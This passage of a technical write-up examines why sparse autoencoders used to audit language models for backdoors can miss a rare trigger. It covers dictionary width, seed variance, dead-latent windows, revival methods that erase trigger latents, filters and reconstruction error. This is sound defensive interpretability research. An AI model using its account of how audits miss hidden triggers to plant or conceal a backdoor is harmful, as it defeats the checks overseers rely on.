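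The outcome depends mostly on how quickly the extra latents stop being useful. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that each feature's loss is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that the loss falls slowly, so a common feature can go on absorbing latents. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary's width. If it is smaller, that number grows only as

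$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for instance, covering ten times as many features takes a dictionary about 27 times as wide. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$ where only the most common feature was many-shaded, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered just 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this badly. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05, which is low enough to cause the problem. But every point on a hollow sphere has the same strength. When they also let the strength vary, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Latents that divide up the same feature should point in nearly the same direction, and the researchers found few that did in published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

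Their estimate of $\alpha$, 0.5 to 0.7, is less convincing. It is based on how steeply firing frequency falls from common to rare latents in those SAEs, and the slopes they report are −0.57 and −0.74. By their formula, the slope should equal $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. The results from Claude 3 Sonnet also suggest this. The threshold there falls in inverse proportion to the number of live latents, so if concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of concepts covered grows in proportion to the number of live latents. Common features therefore probably don't take almost all the new latents, though they clearly take some.

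The model also makes several assumptions that real dictionaries violate:

- Each latent serves exactly one feature.
- Different features occupy perpendicular directions, so their losses simply add up.
- Training finds the best allocation.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give evidence against the first of these. They built artificial activations from 16,384 known, realistically correlated features and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. The best type of SAE identified its features with an average F1 score of about 0.88, while simple supervised classifiers reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. When an SAE has fewer latents than the data has features, it can lower its loss by combining features that tend to appear together into one latent. A trigger might therefore end up as a small part of a latent for something that often accompanies it, such as Latin text.

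Even when a dictionary has enough latents for every feature, training may not find the best allocation. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that a wider dictionary depends more on learning from rare examples, because the added latents have to capture infrequent features. With the usual optimiser, autoencoders learn rare features more slowly than common ones, and the gap grows as the range of frequencies widens.

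Extra width can even make an SAE a worse substitute for the original activations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents on a small Qwen3 model. When they replaced the output of the attention heads with an SAE's reconstruction, the wider SAEs preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers at the same L0. They suspect that splitting broke stable features into less reliable pieces, but did not test this. The result could matter for backdoors because attention heads recognise the French trigger.

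### Why a rare latent may depend on luck

This applies to the best dictionary of a given width, but the one an auditor gets also depends on its random starting weights.

Without special measures to revive dead latents, a latent can learn a trigger only if its initial encoder row overlaps enough with the trigger direction for the latent to fire when the phrase appears. At a frequency of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, training on the many ordinary tokens between triggers can move the encoder row away from that direction. Chance therefore partly determines whether a suitable latent exists at the start and whether it still fires on the trigger when the phrase next appears.

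Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much of a dictionary depends on chance. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed, and matched latents between the two SAEs to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

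On a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only about 30% of them. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, two SAEs with 32,000 latents shared 42%. Among nine SAEs for the smaller model, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, so they weren't all noise. The overlap was smaller in wider dictionaries and grew with longer training. It was also larger among SAEs with an L1 penalty than among TopK SAEs.

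The latents that fired least often were the most likely to have no match. But many unmatched latents fired more often than the typical shared one, so rarity can't be the only cause. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and used decoder directions alone to estimate how often each latent in one SAE reappeared in the others. Latents that reappeared in at most 5% of the SAEs fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that reappeared in at least 95%.

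The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling rather than meaning. Their automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time, against 11% for the stable latents. A trigger phrase is a rare, fixed string, so its latent would seem likely to be unstable too. This is an extrapolation, because even the unstable latents fired about 9,000 times as often as a trigger with a frequency of $2 \times 10^{-7}$. More training reduced the instability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable at 10 billion tokens.

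Width had mixed effects in these experiments. Widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the share of unstable latents from 22% to 9% at one layer of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% at one layer of Pythia-160M. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of very stable latents fell at all three layers tested. A wider dictionary may have room for a trigger without making a given training run more likely to learn it.

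Finding no trigger latent in a single dictionary is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, even if the training text contained the trigger. Suppose a trigger has a 30% chance of getting a latent in each SAE, independently of the others. A single SAE would lack the latent 70% of the time, but at least one of ten would have it 97% of the time. If the chance were 5%, at least one of ten would have it only 40% of the time, and an auditor would need 59 SAEs to reach 95%. The published 30% is the overlap between two dictionaries, not the chance of finding a given feature, and the chance for a very rare trigger could be much lower.

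Auditors can't judge from reconstruction quality whether they have trained an SAE on enough data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, the 50-million-token SAE generally came very close to the reference on reconstruction, but only 29% of its features strictly matched the reference's. At 5 million tokens, only 2% matched, though the reconstruction gap was still modest.

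Training several SAEs also multiplies the number of latents to read. Gerasimov and colleagues reduced the duplication by pooling latents from many runs and keeping one copy of any that pointed in nearly the same direction. To build a more reproducible SAE, they then selected the latents that reappeared most often across runs. An auditor looking for a backdoor would need to be careful with this selection, because a trigger latent found in only one run in twenty would be among the first removed.

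None of these remedies works if the trigger is absent from the training text. Its $p_i$ is then zero, so a latent for it would not reduce the training loss at any width, and training with another seed only gives a different dictionary for the same clean text.

A wider clean-trained dictionary may still appear to do better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* warns that with more latents, one is more likely to match a label by coincidence. The same applies when researchers who know a trigger search a dictionary for the latent that fits it best. To check whether a good match could be coincidence, they could run the same search on harmless phrases of similar length and compare how well the best latents fit.

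## Dead latents and the filters that hide rare ones

About 65% of the latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE were dead. Dead latents waste capacity, so people who train SAEs count them, try to revive them during training, and usually exclude the rest when they study the finished dictionary. A latent that responds only to a rare trigger is also inactive for long stretches, so revival can erase it and filtering can hide it.

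### Why latents die

When a ReLU latent's input is negative, the loss does not depend on the latent's weights, so the gradient is zero and training leaves them unchanged. If the input is negative on every token, the latent can't recover unless a change in the shared offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ happens to raise its input above zero.

One oversized update can kill a latent, and the penalty in an L1 model lowers a latent's input a little each time it fires. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that in TopK models, a latent with a positive input still dies if $k$ other latents always have larger inputs.

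In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. They saw more dead latents when the learning rate was too high, the batches were too small or training ran for too many steps. Gao and colleagues found that larger SAEs have a larger share of dead latents, up to 90% in a 2-million-latent SAE on GPT-2 small when they did nothing to prevent latents from dying.

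A ReLU latent gets no gradient while it is silent, so one that fires only on a trigger keeps its weights almost unchanged between triggers. Revival methods can harm it, however, because they change any latent that has been silent for long enough.

### How trainers count them

Strictly, a dead latent is one that never fires on any input. Nobody can check every input, so trainers choose a window of recent tokens and call a latent dead if it has not fired in that window. The usual windows come from three papers published in 2023 and 2024.

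| Work | Window | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 12,500 training steps (about 102 million activations) during training; 100 million in the final count | 168 of 4,096 (4%) |
| Templeton and colleagues | 10 million tokens at the end of training | 2%, 35% and 65% at 1, 4 and 34 million latents |
| Gao and colleagues | 10 million tokens | 7% at 16 million latents, with countermeasures |

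Work from 2026 uses the same idea with different windows. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a unit as dead if it doesn't activate for 100 training steps on GPT-2, or 1,000 on Mistral, a larger open model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which trains SAE-like networks across several layers, also measures the window in steps. The number of tokens in such a window depends on the batch size. A window of 100 steps covers about 0.8 million tokens with batches of 8,192 tokens, and 13 million with the 131,072-token batches that Gao and colleagues used.

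Sometimes the corpus is small enough that all of it can serve as the window for counting dead latents. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trains SAEs on the embeddings of a medical search system and counts a latent as dead only if it fires on no example in the training corpus or the training queries.

### A healthy latent that looks dead

Suppose a trigger appears at random points in the text with frequency $f$, and a latent fires on every trigger and on nothing else. In a window of $W$ tokens, the latent fires $fW$ times on average, and the probability that it never fires is

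$$P(\text{no firings}) = e^{-fW}$$

The next table applies this to the trigger frequencies calculated earlier, using the 10-million-token window and the longer one from Bricken and colleagues.

| Trigger frequency | Average firings in 10 million tokens | Chance of none | Average firings in 102 million tokens | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 100 | almost zero | 1,000 | almost zero |
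| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2 | 14% | 20 | almost zero |
| $2.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.2 | 81% | 2 | 12% |
| $1 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.01 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

With a 10-million-token window, a latent that detects its trigger perfectly looks dead about 14% of the time if the trigger has a frequency of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per token. At $10^{-5}$ this essentially never happens, and at $10^{-9}$ the latent nearly always looks dead. If triggers arrive in clumps, the gaps between them are longer, so a working latent is more likely to be counted as dead.

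A less precise latent is less likely to look dead. If it also fired on two ordinary tokens for every trigger, it would fire six times in 10 million tokens on average, and the chance that it never fired would be about one in 400. The precise latents, which an auditor would most like to find, are therefore the most likely to look dead.

To keep the chance of wrongly counting a latent as dead below 1%, the window has to be about $4.6/f$ tokens long, where $f$ is the fraction of tokens on which the latent fires. For $f = 2 \times 10^{-7}$ that is 23 million tokens, which is easy to arrange. For $f = 10^{-9}$ it is 4.6 billion, more than the 4 billion tokens on which Antoun and colleagues trained each SAE.

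Some of the latents that Templeton and colleagues counted as dead may also have worked. A latent that fired at a frequency of $8.5 \times 10^{-8}$, roughly the 50% threshold for their largest SAE, would have a 43% chance of not firing in their 10-million-token sample. Nobody knows how many of the roughly 22 million "dead" latents worked but didn't fire in the sample, though most were probably unused.

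Some latents counted as dead still fire. On artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many latents in BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with a low L0 fired occasionally, but too rarely for the detection window to catch. They take this as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution, so these were probably not good latents for rare features, though a count of firings alone could not distinguish the two.

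### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by giving them new weights, a method they call resampling. It has six steps:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every latent that has been silent for the last 12,500 steps.
2. Run the current SAE on 819,200 random activations and record the loss on each.
3. For each dead latent, pick one of these activations at random, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
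4. Scale that activation to length 1 and use it as the latent's new decoder direction.
5. Point the encoder row in the same direction, at a fifth of the average length among live latents, and set the latent's offset to zero.
6. Clear the optimiser's stored averages for the weights that changed.

The short encoder row makes the new latent fire weakly at first, so it disturbs the rest of the SAE less. The loss still jumped after each resampling, and resampling too often made training diverge. The last resampling came a tenth of the way through a million-step run, so latents that died later were never resampled.

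Step 3 favours inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, which may include a triggered token that has no trigger latent. But it can only pick such a token if the random subset contains one. At a frequency of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, the subset would contain 0.16 triggered tokens on average, so there is only about a 15% chance that it contains any.

Suppose the subset has one triggered token, and its loss is three times that of an ordinary token. Because the loss is squared, this token is nine times as likely to be picked as an ordinary one, but there are over 800,000 others. With 1,000 dead latents to reset, the chance that at least one receives the triggered token is about 1%. If its loss were ten times the ordinary one, the chance would be 11%. If triggered tokens occurred at a rate of $10^{-5}$, the subset would have about eight of them, and the chances for these two losses would be roughly 9%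 and 63%.

A new latent that copies a triggered activation still doesn't point along the trigger direction $t$, because the activation also includes everything else the model represents at that token. If the rest of the activation is perpendicular to $t$ and five times as long as the part along $t$, the latent starts with a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with $t$. Training then has to refine it, probably while it fires on many ordinary tokens.

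*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) instead resets each dead latent to the reconstruction error on an input. This would suit a trigger better, since the error leaves out whatever the SAE already represents. If the rest of the error on the token is perpendicular to $t$ and no longer than the trigger's part, the reset latent's cosine similarity with $t$ is at least 0.7. But this method picks inputs uniformly at random, so it doesn't favor those the SAE reconstructs badly.

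### The auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues revive latents gradually, with an extra term in the loss that they call AuxK. It resembles an earlier method known as ghost gradients. For each token, they first take the reconstruction error $e$ left by the live latents. They then take the dead latents with the largest activations, typically 512 of them, and use the same decoder to build an estimate $\hat{e}$ of that error. The extra term is

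$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

and training minimises $\mathcal{L} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. Dead latents now receive a gradient, which moves them towards whatever the live ones miss. This adds about 10% to the computing cost. Gao and colleagues also started each encoder row in the same direction as its decoder column, and they credit the two changes together for most of the fall in dead latents.

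In *Explanations that Transfer*, an SAE with 9,216 latents, of which 64 could be active at once, had an average of 2,713 dead latents without the auxiliary loss and 38 with it. Allowing 256 active latents also helped, reducing the number of dead latents to 374 without any auxiliary loss. We would expect this if many latents die by losing the TopK competition.

If no latent represents the trigger, the error $e$ on a triggered token contains all of $a\,t$, so the auxiliary loss pushes dead latents directly towards $t$. The trigger also has less competition than in the main loss, because the features that live latents already represent are mostly gone from the error. But at a trigger frequency of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, only about one in 38 of Gao and colleagues' batches would contain a trigger, and the same dead latents are learning to reconstruct the errors on all the other tokens.

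Gao and colleagues rescale the auxiliary loss separately for each token because the size of the error changes during training. This may weaken the preference further. If they divide by the size of that token's own error, a poorly reconstructed token counts no more than a well reconstructed one.

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) notes that many inactive latents receive no gradient because their inputs are negative and a ReLU in the auxiliary calculation sets those inputs to zero. The paper instead uses a leaky rectifier, which lets a small signal through for negative inputs. In a synthetic test, latents that had received no gradient under the ReLU received one under the leaky rectifier.

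Reviving dead latents can't help with a trigger that is absent from the training text. Resampling copies activations and AuxK fits reconstruction errors, and neither the activations nor the errors contain $a\,t$. Revival moves the spare latents to other features that the SAE represents badly, so a dictionary with almost no dead latents can still have no latent for the trigger.

### When revival erases a trigger latent

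An SAE may learn a trigger latent and then lose it. Resampling is the clearest case, because it replaces both the encoder row and the decoder direction of any latent that has been silent for the whole window. If a trigger occurs at a rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, its latent is practically safe with the window of about 102 million activations, but with a window of 10 million tokens it has a 14% chance of being erased at each check. Gao and colleagues used the 10-million-token window when they trained L1 models for comparison on GPT-2 small, and they resampled four times. A latent for such a trigger that existed before the first check would have had about a 44% chance of losing its weights at least once.

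The auxiliary loss does less damage. It changes a latent only while the latent counts as dead, and the next trigger normally ends that period. At $2 \times 10^{-7}$, this takes another 5 million tokens on average, or about 38 of Gao and colleagues' batches. Two things affect how far the latent drifts in the meantime:

- **The number of other dead latents.** If fewer than 512 are dead, AuxK can use all of them on every token. If a million are dead, as in the 16-million-latent SAE, a trigger latent would seldom be among the 512 most active on ordinary text.
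- **The treatment of negative inputs.** A trigger latent with a negative input on ordinary tokens is safe behind a ReLU, which blocks the gradient there. A leaky rectifier removes this protection, so the change that rescues more dead latents also exposes healthy ones that are waiting for a rare input.

Nobody seems to have measured how often either method erases a useful latent. Trainers could do so with little extra work by saving a copy of each latent before resetting it and testing the copies on a rare phrase they planted in the training text.

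### The ultra-low-frequency cluster

Early experiments gave researchers good reason to distrust rare latents. Bricken and colleagues plotted how often each latent fired and found two groups in many of their SAEs. In one example, the frequent group centred on a firing frequency of about $10^{-5}$ and the rare group on about $10^{-7}$. Almost all the latents in the frequent group had a clear meaning, but almost none in the rare group did.

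Bricken and colleagues concluded that the rare group, which they named the ultralow density cluster, was a by-product of SAE training and didn't reflect anything in the language model. Longer training killed more of these latents, so many of them may have been dying when training stopped.

Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work, found an even larger cluster. In his SAE, more than half of the latents fired on less than 0.01% of tokens. Nearly all of their encoder rows pointed in the same direction, though their decoder directions differed, and a single input activated 95% of them. The shared direction also appeared with other random seeds, so he suspected it reflected something real in the model, but he couldn't work out what. When he forced the SAE to avoid that direction, a new cluster formed along another one.

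Later SAEs don't always have this cluster. Gao and colleagues saw only one group in their TopK models, with log firing frequencies roughly following a bell curve. They note that AuxK makes $10^{-7}$ "in some sense the minimum density", because a latent that fires less than once in 10 million tokens counts as dead and gets extra updates. The small weight on the auxiliary loss may let some latents fall below this density.

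A trigger with a frequency of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ is just above that floor and close to the centre of the early cluster. On a plot of firing frequencies, its latent would be indistinguishable from the meaningless ones. Bricken and colleagues separated the two groups more reliably by also comparing each latent's offset and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors. A good trigger latent might stand out on those measures, since its encoder has to detect roughly the direction that its decoder adds, but nobody appears to have tested this.

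### Filters that remove a trigger latent

Bricken and colleagues excluded dead and ultralow density latents from their further analysis. In their main SAE, 168 latents were dead and 292 were ultralow density, together 11% of the dictionary. The exclusion made sense because they wanted to know whether typical latents were interpretable, but it would be risky in a backdoor audit. They set the cut-off at one firing per million examples and also considered other unusual properties. A perfect latent for a trigger with a frequency of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ would fire about 20 times in 100 million tokens, a fifth of the number needed to reach the frequency cut-off.

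Rules about the number of examples can also hide rare latents. To generate automated descriptions, Bricken and colleagues showed a language model dozens of examples of each latent firing and dropped latents with fewer than 20 examples. Gao and colleagues tested another kind of automatic description, using up to 16 activations to write each one and 16 more to check how much it covered. Collecting 32 firings of the same trigger latent would take about 160 million tokens.

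All these figures assume that the text used to study the SAE contains the trigger as often as the training text did. A developer might publish an SAE trained on a corpus with a few poisoned documents, and an outside auditor might then examine it with public text that lacks the trigger. Even if the SAE had an excellent trigger latent, that latent would never fire on the auditor's text. The auditor would count it as dead, even with a longer window.

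If a latent for the trigger fires weakly on similar phrases in clean text, it won't be counted as dead, but a frequency filter may still remove it. If it isn't removed, its strongest examples in clean text (Templeton and colleagues draw theirs from the top 20) will all be phrases that only resemble the trigger, and it will get a harmless label. The only clue would be its unusually low activations, which the auditor couldn't recognise as low without knowing how strongly the latent fires on the real trigger.

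Antoun and colleagues avoided most of these filters because they knew the trigger and ranked latents by how well they separated triggered prompts from other text. But their steering test still depended on clean text, because they set the steering strength in proportion to the latent's estimated maximum activation on prompts without the trigger. Taken literally, this rule gives a strength of zero for a latent that never fires on such prompts, so a perfectly specific trigger latent would appear to have no effect. Steering with some of their latents did produce French, so the estimated maximum for those latents can't have been zero.

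An auditor can study a silent latent without any text that activates it, because its decoder direction is still in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues used each latent's direction to calculate which output words it makes more likely. This works well in a one-layer model, but it would probably miss the French trigger in the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, where simple classifiers still labelled the signal as English. Steering with each silent latent at a fixed strength is a better test, but for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE it would mean generating text for about 22 million latents.

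## Where the trigger's signal goes when no latent represents it

Even if no latent in a clean-trained dictionary, active or silent, represents the trigger, the trigger phrase still changes the model's activations whenever it appears. That change must go into the SAE's reconstruction, into the reconstruction error, or partly into each.

### Why "cannot represent" needs care

Geometrically, a dictionary with no latent for the trigger direction $t$ can usually still represent it as a combination of other latents. An SAE with 131,072 latents on activations with 4,096 entries has 32 times as many decoder directions as it needs to span the space. Latents can't have negative activations, but unless the decoder directions all lie in one half of the space, some combination of at most 4,096 latents will add up to $t$ exactly.

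The dictionary lacks a short combination. SAEs commonly have an L0 of around 60 to 100, and those few latents have to account for everything else on the token as well. We can estimate how far they would get by treating the decoder directions as random. With $n$ latents and $d$ dimensions, the closest one to $t$ has a cosine similarity of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 11.8}{4096}} \approx 0.076$$

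A single latent can capture a share of the signal's squared length equal to the square of its cosine similarity with $t$, and here that share is about 0.6%. If the SAE could combine the 100 latents closest to $t$ in the best proportions, they would capture about 23%.

A short combination can also be exact without containing anything that looks like a trigger latent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that vary along a single direction $v$. If the SAE may use two or more latents at a time, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct these activations perfectly, and two of them can do so with latents that are almost perpendicular to each other's. The proof uses pairs of latents on either side of $v$:

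$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u$$

where $u$ is perpendicular to $v$. When both fire equally, their sideways parts cancel. At an angle of 80°, each latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with $v$ and has to fire at 2.9 times the signal's strength. Ablating one of them leaves an error 2.9 times as long as the signal itself, which is worse than ablating both.

Nothing in clean training would favor a pair that cancels in this way for a trigger absent from the data. But the proof shows that when a dictionary does preserve the backdoor, the effect of ablating one latent may be poor evidence of what that latent represents.

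### Following the signal through the encoder

Write the activation on a triggered token as $c + a\,t$, where $c$ is the activation without the trigger's contribution. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the SAE's reconstruction when we add $a\,t$ to $c$, and let $e$ be the reconstruction error. Then

$$e(c + a\,t) = e(c) + a\,t - \Delta$$

Any part of the trigger's signal that the reconstruction doesn't capture stays in the error. As before, the trigger changes the input to latent $i$ by $a\,(w_i \cdot t)$, so how much is captured depends on how the encoder rows $w_i$ align with $t$ and how close each latent already is to firing.

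In the simplest case, no latent starts or stops firing, and almost all of $a\,t$ passes into the error. The activations of latents that were already firing change slightly. If 60 latents are firing, each with matching encoder and decoder directions that are random with respect to $t$, together they recover about 1.5% of the signal.

With $a = 10$, even the closest latent in the random dictionary receives an extra input of only 0.76. Under the earlier L1 penalty with $\lambda = 2$, a latent lowers the loss only if it can contribute more than $\lambda/2 = 1$. An encoder with well-chosen thresholds should therefore leave this latent off unless something else on the token also activates it.

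The error barely grows either. If it is normally 30 units long, adding a perpendicular signal 10 units long makes it 31.6 units long. An auditor looking only at the size of the error would probably not notice the signal.

In the second outcome, latents for related things fire and carry part of the signal. For example, the encoder row and decoder direction of a latent for Latin text might both have cosine similarity $r$ with $t$. If the latent responds in full, it adds $r\,a$ along its own direction. The component of this along $t$ is $r^2 a$, and the rest is orthogonal to $t$. The table shows this for $a = 10$.

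| Cosine similarity with $t$ | Signal restored along $t$ | Signal added in other directions | Share of squared length captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 64% |

At a cosine similarity of 0.5, later layers receive a quarter of the trigger signal, along with a larger signal for generic Latin. Several related latents together could restore more of the trigger signal. Whether the payload still appears depends on how sharply the later layers respond to a weakened signal. Training the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger probably makes that response sharper, so partial reconstruction may often not be enough to produce the payload.

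The last outcome applies to TopK models, which keep only the latents with the largest inputs on each token. Suppose that on some token the weakest latent kept has an input of 1.5, and another is dropped with an input of 1.0. If the second latent's encoder row has a cosine similarity of 0.07 with $t$, a trigger of strength 10 raises its input to 1.7, and it replaces the first. The reconstruction then loses a feature that was present and exaggerates one that was weaker.

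In this example, the squared error falls by $1.7^2 - 1.5^2 = 0.64$ if the two directions are perpendicular, so a better reconstruction score can hide the substitution. The error still contains nearly all of $a\,t$. Latents in ReLU and JumpReLU models don't compete in this way, although a very strong trigger could push many unrelated latents over their thresholds at once.

### When the related latent stays silent

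The second outcome depends on a latent for Latin text firing on all Latin text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found that latents often fail to fire on some of the inputs they appear to represent, and traced these gaps to the sparsity penalty.

This problem, called feature absorption, arises when one feature implies another. The word "short", for example, always starts with S. An ideal dictionary would use two latents for that token, one for the word and one for the letter. But an SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short" and keep the letter latent off for that word. It then reconstructs the activation equally well with one latent instead of two.

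If the two feature directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, separate latents incur an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent pointing along their sum fires at $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$.

Chanin and colleagues first showed absorption in a toy setting with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made the second feature fire only when the first did. After this change, the first latent fired on the first feature only when the second was absent, and the second latent's decoder direction became a mixture of the two features. The other two latents were unaffected.

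They found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's published SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. One latent in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B identified tokens starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so contributed a similar amount. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

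*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every SAE it tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. Its measurements probably understate how common absorption is, because they count only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and a single other latent clearly dominates. They also stop at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, and by later layers the model has already moved the letter information to another token.

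Absorption requires the two features to occur together in the training text, so a dictionary trained on clean data can't absorb $t$ itself into another latent. Absorption can still affect which latents respond to the trigger. If ordinary writing about church music gave "Magnificat" its own latent, that latent may have absorbed part of the Latin direction, and the general Latin latent may not activate on the word. An auditor who monitored the Latin latent for suspicious phrases would then miss the trigger.

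If the training text contains the trigger, the trigger latent may absorb the Latin direction. Ablating the latent would then remove information about Latin as well as the trigger, making it harder to isolate the trigger's causal effect.

Antoun and colleagues describe Matryoshka SAEs as a way to reduce absorption. In the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, these SAEs recovered slightly more of the moderately common features than the other types did, but missed some of the most common ones. They still missed the rare ones, so reducing absorption would not by itself produce a latent for the trigger.

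### What reconstruction errors contain

If most of the signal ends up in the error, what else the error contains matters. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of hundreds of published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran about 247,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of English text, through the models and tried to predict each error from the activation that produced it.

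They used ordinary linear regression. It finds the matrix $B$ that makes $Bx$ as close as possible to the error $e(x)$, and this splits the error in two:

$$e(x) = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{e(x) - Bx}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

They fitted $B$ on 150,000 tokens and tested it on the rest. The linear part explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with a single linear probe explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

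The two parts behave differently as dictionaries grow. At a fixed L0 in the middle layers, wider SAEs had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. A wider SAE learns more features, so the features that a smaller one lacks must have been in the part that shrank. Engels and colleagues express the idea with a model of the activation as a sum of linear features $y_i$ with strengths $w_i$, plus a dense remainder that no small set of directions can capture. If the SAE has learned the $m$ most common features, its error is

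$$e(x) = \sum_{i>m} w_i\,y_i + \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x)$$

The first term is the unlearned features, and the third is the mistakes the SAE makes on features it has learned. They hypothesize that linear error consists mostly of the first two terms and nonlinear error mostly of the third.

Several tests support it, although the differences are modest. In one, new SAEs were trained separately on the linear and nonlinear error from a Gemma 2 9B SAE, where the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Another test used artificial activations built from an SAE's own latents, with known amounts of each kind of error added. The estimates of the dense and introduced parts correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90.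 A similar test with random vectors didn't work as expected.

A trigger that no latent represents belongs in the first term, among the unlearned features, but a split fitted on clean text won't necessarily assign it to the linear part. The regression was fitted without the trigger, so its prediction $B(a\,t)$ depends on how badly the SAE reconstructs ordinary content that lies along $t$. If the SAE reconstructs that content well, the regression predicts almost no error in that direction, and the trigger's signal shows up as nonlinear error. An auditor who searched only the linear part for missing features could overlook it.

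Training a second SAE on the errors wouldn't help, because errors on clean text don't contain $a\,t$.

A better encoder doesn't recover much either. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches for a good set of latents for each activation, using as many as the original SAE did. Unexplained variance fell by only 3% to 5%, and nonlinear error hardly changed. They tested this on ordinary text, where the dictionary suits the activations. For a trigger direction $t$ perpendicular to everything the SAE has learned, the search could only approximate $t$ from poor matches, each replacing a latent needed to reconstruct the rest of the token's activation.

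Because error size is predictable, someone running a deployed model could monitor for triggers by flagging tokens whose error is much longer than the probe predicts. The 5% increase in the earlier example would probably be too small to distinguish from the probe's own inaccuracy, so this would work only for strong triggers, and only after a trigger had appeared in the input.

### Errors that the model still uses

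Researchers who trace how a model produces an answer usually keep the reconstruction error. *Sparse feature circuits*, a common method, inserts an SAE at each layer but adds back whatever the SAE missed, so the model's output doesn't change. Researchers can then measure how much each latent and each error term contributes to that output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the method to all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, with 425,984 latents in total. Chanin and colleagues also kept the error term in their spelling experiments, to avoid changing the model's output.

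The practice can make a circuit look more complete than it is, because an error term may contribute a lot to the output in a way nobody can interpret. A preliminary experiment on Gemma-2-2B measured how much error terms contribute. The model had to choose the right verb after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". The researchers kept only prompts on which the model was confident, and started from a circuit of about 1,000 latents and error terms. They scored the circuit by how much of the model's preference for the correct verb it preserved. A score of 0 meant the preference left when every component was replaced with its average value, and 1 meant the preference of the whole model.

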